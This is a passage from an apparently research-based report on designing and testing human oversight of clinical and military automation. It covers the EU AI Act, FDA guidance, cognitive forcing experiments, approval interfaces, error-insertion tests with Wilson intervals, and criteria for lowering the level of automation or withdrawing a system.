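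The requirements may also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 14, needn't apply. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that manufacturers wanted medical devices to follow only the medical device regulations, and that the European Parliament proposed something similar. The final law made that change only for machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Until 2028, the main requirements will come from the medical device regulations, which already require manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use but have no equivalent of Article 14's list.

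### What American guidance asks for

The FDA treats advice and automatic control separately. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which advisory programs count as medical devices. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

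The last criterion is the most relevant to the interface. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe who the software is for, what data it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and how well it performed in studies. The output should also show relevant patient information and point out missing or unexpected data. This information should allow the clinician to rely on their own judgement rather than primarily on the software's recommendation.

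Software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time for a review. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can escape regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours can't. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason and cites a 2004 paper by Cummings. The rule is sensible, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Because the criterion depends on the intended use, a developer can also describe a program as non-urgent and sell it to a hospital where doctors have 20 seconds per patient. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can do the review.

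Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device and may need FDA review, as the retinopathy and mammography programs do. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also counts as a device. This could matter in Utah, because a state can't waive federal law. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that the state's only promise is not to enforce its own rules on unprofessional conduct if Doctronic keeps to its contract. The guidance doesn't mention automated renewals, so it is unclear how the FDA would treat a system that renews a drug without advising anyone.

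FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is the main document on automatic control. It covers insulin pumps, ventilators, and machines that adjust anaesthetics or blood pressure drugs. Devices should show users which mode they are in, when they switch modes, and the conditions for starting and ending each automatic mode. Manufacturers should describe every "fallback mode", the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation.

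The guidance also asks manufacturers to compare the device with normal care. A doctor may look at the whole patient before changing a dose, while the device uses one measurement. Even that measurement may be a substitute, since a ventilator for newborns may have to rely on a skin sensor because it can't continuously measure oxygen in the blood directly. Two closed loops can also interfere with each other, as when one machine gives an anaesthetic that lowers blood pressure and another gives a drug to raise it.

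Manufacturers should consider users' complacency, automation bias, and loss of situation awareness and skill. If they run clinical studies, the FDA wants them to record what users do when a fault occurs and the device enters a fallback mode. This is better than asking users whether they understand the device, because it comes close to testing whether they can take over. But both documents are guidance, so manufacturers can choose another approach if it satisfies the law.

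### Disagreement about leaving the doctor out

When AI is better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the result worse, as the pooled experiments found. In 2025 the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that hospitals should therefore let AI handle some cases alone and doctors handle others. But in a 2020 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America had doubted that the agency could assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without much stricter testing and monitoring. One of their concerns was that programs often do worse in hospitals that did not supply their training data.

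A program may beat the average radiologist in a trial and still fail badly when a hospital buys a new scanner. If nobody reads the images the program clears, the hospital may not notice for years. Radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared images, which would cost far less than reading them all and provide the feedback that autonomous screening lacks.

Utah's authorities disagree about the renewal trial. The state's AI office approved it to reduce routine work and improve access. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the Medical Licensing Board wrote to the office about the trial in April. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians responsible for licensing complained that the trial had blindsided them. The board has a professional interest in keeping prescribing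 for clinicians, but it also handles cases in which prescribing goes wrong. Because the trial suspends the state's rules on professional conduct, it needed the board's advice before it began.

Patients have sometimes wanted more automation than regulators would allow. From about 2014, people with diabetes connected their pumps and sensors with homemade software, because no company sold an automated system they could use. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after one patient had an insulin overdose. A 2022 trial with 97 people found that an open-source system kept users in the target glucose range for 14 percentage points more of the time than a pump and sensor without automatic control. In 2023 the FDA cleared an app based on the homemade software.

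But these were unusually skilled and motivated patients, who understood their systems and accepted the risk for themselves. The general public is more divided. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. Yet 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, while only 40% would want an AI-driven robot to take part in their surgery. People's acceptance seems to depend more on the task than on their general attitude to automation.

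A hospital with enough staff can respect this by letting patients ask for a doctor to make the decision instead. It should tell them if the doctor is likely to be less accurate. Patients have much less of a choice in a clinic where the alternative to the machine is a six-month wait, so their agreement there doesn't show that the level of automation is acceptable.

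## Building the interface at the chosen level and checking it in use

Suppose two hospitals run the same heparin-dosing software at level 5. One hospital's screen shows the new dose and an "accept" button. The other's also shows the last three clotting results and marks the newest as nine hours old. Both have control by consent, but only the second gives the nurse much chance of noticing that the software used an old result.

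### Showing the data behind a proposal

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish between highlighting data, which leaves the rest visible, and filtering it, which removes the rest. Wickens's example is a cockpit display that warns of collisions. At a low level of automation it shows all nearby aircraft, and at a high level it shows only the one most likely to be a threat. If the software picks the wrong aircraft, a pilot with the filtered display can't see the right one. Highlighting is safer, but it doesn't make people look at what the software left unmarked, as the experiment with breast-screening readers suggests.

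Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003), the data behind a recommendation should be visible or accessible, and evidence from other sources should be as prominent as the machine's own cues. But users may not look at data that is accessible but not visible. Wickens describes a model in which people look at a display more often if it stands out, is close to where they are already looking, changes often and matters to their task. The model predicts that people rarely check a distant display that seldom changes, even if they value it. For example, a busy nurse may never open a second tab that contains a clotting result.

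Showing everything clutters the interface and makes the important facts harder to find. A designer can instead go through the software's past errors, work out which fact would have exposed each one, and put those few facts beside the proposal.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a more active approach called "defeaters", in which the system displays reasons to doubt its recommendation. It might point out that a scan is blurred, or show laboratory values that fit a different diagnosis. They acknowledge that too many defeaters could overload people or lead them to click the warnings away. Defeaters also can't replace independent evidence, since a system that has mixed up two patients will look for contrary evidence in the wrong patient's record.

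The FAA standard also recommends showing how certain the machine is and why. A percentage helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the proposals marked "90%" are right. If only 80% are right, the display encourages too much trust. The reason for the doubt can be more useful than the number. An air defence operator who sees only "Hostile, 90%" can't tell that the label rests on an unanswered coded query.

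### Measures that slow acceptance

Some designs are meant to make people think before they accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these "cognitive forcing functions" with 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

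Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, sometimes along with a confidence figure if the AI was unsure. The rest had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
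| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Accuracy across all questions also hardly improved. The averages imply that people with a forcing measure were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The researchers didn't test this difference, which may be due to chance.

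If this effect is real, forcing could do more harm than good when the machine is reliable. If a machine is wrong once in 100 decisions and the same rates apply, forcing would prevent about 0.2 errors on the wrong proposal and add about five on the 99 right ones. It would be worthwhile only if following a wrong proposal were about 26 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a fatal overdose, but hardly of a routine dose that the nurse can correct an hour later, so designers should probably save forcing for decisions where errors would be severe or irreversible.

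The three measures didn't differ significantly, and adding the confidence figure didn't significantly improve on the explanation alone, although the 2026 trial with physicians had a better result with cues about reliability. Asking for the operator's own answer first has the added advantage of recording what the operator thought before seeing the machine's answer. A fixed wait is easier to build, but waiting 30 seconds on each of 300 recommendations a day would take the two reviewers two and a half of their 16 hours.

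When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated them lower for trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct answers, including the replacement, from 2% to 11%. The rate for other participants rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't significant. The study took participants about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether, after six months, a nurse would still think before answering or would type any number to get to the next screen.

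Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2023 research in which a system's explanations didn't reliably stop people from accepting its wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to do so. As an alternative, they suggest "reflection machines", programs that ask questions instead of giving answers. One might ask a doctor which other diagnoses could fit, or point out that the patient is unusual.

They support this mainly with argument and give no trial figures for how many errors it prevents. They accept that it takes too long for decisions made within seconds, and that compulsory questions can become another formality. They also warn about adding effort in the wrong place. If a hospital makes doctors write a long justification for rejecting a recommendation but none for accepting it, doctors have a reason to accept. For high-risk decisions, the form should be equally long either way.

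### A deliberate action in place of one button

Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when software selects an action, people should still carry out part of it, because this gives them a last chance to catch an error. In their example, a pilot who types a new route into the flight computer may notice a mistake that they would miss if they only pressed an "accept" button.

However, Hahn and Hansman (1992) found some evidence against this in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*. Airline pilots flew a simulator and received five changes of route or altitude on each flight, two of them wrong. One sent the aircraft into bad weather, and the other might direct it to a runway its destination didn't have. The pilots either typed each change into the flight computer or loaded it automatically with two keystrokes.

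Pilots detected more of the errors when the new route loaded automatically than when they typed it in. Hahn and Hansman think typing distracted pilots from checking whether the route made sense. They say only that automatic loading "may be superior", and the simulator's unfamiliar keyboard layout probably put typing at a disadvantage. An earlier experiment with six pilots and 60 wrong instructions had weakly suggested the opposite, but it was too small to be conclusive and varied the display along with the automation.

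Requiring an operator to approve the automation's actions is a poor safeguard by itself. Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish wrong goals, such as instructions to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft, from wrong implementations, where the automation does more, less or something other than the pilot expects (*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). Olson and Sarter (2001) tested 30 pilots on eight simulated descents with such problems (*Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*). The pilots often approved actions they should have stopped, especially under time pressure. They did worst on wrong implementations, particularly when the automation did more than they expected.

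A general warning to distrust the machine might not help. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots with little trust in the automation were worse at detecting problems, as were those with high trust in air traffic control. The findings suggest instead that an approval screen should list everything that will change, including side effects the operator didn't ask for.

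The deliberate action should therefore help the person check the proposal. For example, a nurse could type in the latest clotting result from the laboratory's own report. The software could then compare it with its own data and keep the pump from starting if the two differ. Retyping the proposed dose would not show the nurse whether it is right. Similarly, an officer approving an attack on a building could mark it on a recent image and enter the date when someone last confirmed what the building was used for. Each step catches only some errors (the nurse's wouldn't reveal swapped blood samples), so a designer would have to test whether it catches enough to justify the time.

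### Levels that change with workload

With adaptive automation, the level changes during use. A missile battery might require the operator's consent when there are few tracks and switch to operator veto when there are many. Under the FAA standard, automation should help most when workload is highest. One suggested trigger is when the operator has begun to ignore a critical amount of information, since overloaded people may not realise they need help. The standard also cites laboratory experiments in which performance didn't decline when people alternated between manual and automatic control in ten-minute cycles. Regular manual periods may therefore help operators stay alert and keep their skills.

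The danger is that the level rises just when the operator is least likely to notice. An operator who thinks the battery still needs consent to fire may leave a doubtful track alone, but under veto the battery will fire at it unless the operator stops it. The commanders of the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 made a similar mistake about what the battery would do next, although it hadn't changed level by itself. A sudden drop in level can be just as dangerous, as when the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected and left the pilots in control.

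The FAA standard advises against unexpected changes, but it also accepts that the system may have to start a change when workload rises quickly, which is when the operator is least likely to expect one. A designer can avoid much of this conflict by adapting only the first two stages. Under heavy load, the software could sort tracks by urgency or combine duplicates while still requiring the operator's consent to fire. If the authority to fire also has to change, the commander should set the conditions beforehand and the operator should confirm the switch. The screen should then show what will happen if nobody responds.

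### Override rates and records

Once a system is in service, the easiest thing to measure is how often operators override it, but this rate doesn't show whether they rejected the proposals that were wrong, as with the two doctors who each approved 98 out of 100. A low rate may mean that the software is good, that operators have stopped checking, or that overriding takes too many clicks. A sudden change in the rate, for example after a software update or a cut in staff, is worth investigating.

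To find the software errors that nurses missed, a hospital has to review proposals they accepted. If independent pharmacists check a random 500 and find three wrong, the estimate is 60 uncaught errors in every 10,000 accepted proposals, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 175. The pharmacists should judge each case before they learn what the software proposed, or they may accept its errors too.

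Reviewers also need to know what the operator could see at the time. Under the FAA standard, users should be able to print the screens, data and rules behind a recommendation. A current system can save all this automatically, along with the software version, the automation level in use, any initial answer from the operator, which evidence the operator opened and how long the decision took. These records can protect operators from unfair blame by showing that they had no chance to notice an error. However, a record that someone opened a page doesn't prove they read it, and if managers discipline staff for short viewing times, staff will learn to leave pages open without reading them.

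### Inserting known errors in simulation

The most direct test of the interface is to give operators proposals that the testers know are wrong. The FAA standard requires testing an automated system's failure modes as well as its normal operation, and testing the system with representative users in realistic conditions before it enters service. Its provisions on showing data and uncertainty are only recommendations. Operators and software both change, so a hospital or army should repeat the tests at regular intervals and after every major update.

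Suppose a hospital inserts 50 wrong doses among many right ones in a simulator, and its nurses catch 35. The catch rate is 70%, but another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different result. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

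With p = 0.7 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. The earlier example with 10,000 decisions assumed that operators under consent catch 60% of errors. A result of 35 out of 50 is compatible with that assumption but doesn't confirm it, because the true rate could be 57%. If nurses caught 140 out of 200, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%, and the hospital could be fairly confident that the assumption holds.

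The formula treats the 50 results as independent. If ten nurses each see five errors, one careless nurse can affect five results, so the real uncertainty is larger. The average can also hide a serious weakness. The nurses might have caught 24 of 25 doses meant for another patient but only 11 of 25 based on an old clotting result. The hospital should then fix the display of old results, even if it accepts 70% overall.

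Testers also have to count how many correct proposals operators reject, because an operator who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors. The errors have to be rare, unlike in Hahn and Hansman's experiment, where two of every five instructions were wrong. Otherwise operators will be unusually alert. If errors make up 1% of proposals, a test with 50 errors needs 5,000 proposals. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 42 hours, or roughly two hours for each of 20 nurses.

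An inserted error must also be clearly wrong. In their analysis of routing errors, Hahn and Hansman left out routes that led away from the destination, because air traffic controllers often send aircraft on odd detours to keep them apart. One pilot told them that crews flying into New York "expect anything". A hospital should have several specialists agree that a dose is wrong before counting a nurse's approval of it as a failure.

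These tests must not put real patients or targets at risk. In the example, the nurses missed 15 wrong doses, which 15 patients would have received on a working ward. A false target on a live weapon console could lead to a real launch, and an operator who suspects a drill might ignore a real attack. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, but missing one puts nobody in danger. A fake tumour in a real patient's scan could distract a radiologist from a real one or lead to a needless biopsy.

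The FAA standard recommends that a decision aid enter simulation mode only on an explicit command and look noticeably different while in it. Using recorded cases on separate equipment that can't deliver a drug or launch a weapon is safer still. Operators will know they are being tested, so the catch rate may not match their everyday performance. The hospital can check for a difference using the random review of accepted proposals.

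### Changing the level or withdrawing the system

Before testing the system, the hospital or army should write down which results will lead to which decisions. Otherwise people who depend on the system may find reasons to accept whatever the tests show.

| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Operators miss errors because they lack time or information | Send them fewer proposals or fix the display, then test again, with a lower level in the meantime if the errors are serious |
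| Operators have enough time and information but still accept errors that they would avoid when deciding for themselves | Lower the level, for example from one recommendation to a short list |
| Operators cause more harm by refusing right proposals than they prevent by stopping wrong ones | Consider a higher level for that kind of decision, if its errors are reversible and no moral or legal rule requires a person's approval |
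| Operators can't catch a serious kind of error at any level they have time to work at | Withdraw the system from that use |
| The system causes serious harm that nobody can explain, or fails to keep usable records | Suspend it until someone finds and fixes the cause |

In the heparin example, if the hospital needs a catch rate of at least 60%, a result of 20 out of 50 would justify acting at once, because its interval (about 28% to 54%) is below 60%. After a result of 35 out of 50, the hospital would need a larger test. The hospital should require stronger evidence to raise the level than to lower it, since a higher level removes some of the checks that would reveal a mistake. Lowering the level is also risky if nurses have forgotten how to work out a dose, so the hospital has to test them at the lower level too.

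Any operator should be able to stop the system for a particular patient or target immediately, without asking permission. A named person should be able to lower the level of automation or suspend the system everywhere. That person needs access to the records and shouldn't be responsible for goals that the system helps to meet. In a hospital this could be the head of patient safety, and in an army it could be a safety officer outside the unit that uses the weapon. The manufacturer should have to report faults found elsewhere and shouldn't be able to raise the level through a software update.

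Restoring a suspended system should be harder than suspending it, because failing to find the cause of a fault isn't evidence that the cause has gone, as the second fatal Therac-25 overdose in Tyler showed. Suspension can also kill people if nothing replaces the system, so a suspension order for insulin pumps has to come with injections and instructions, and one for a missile battery has to specify what will defend the town.
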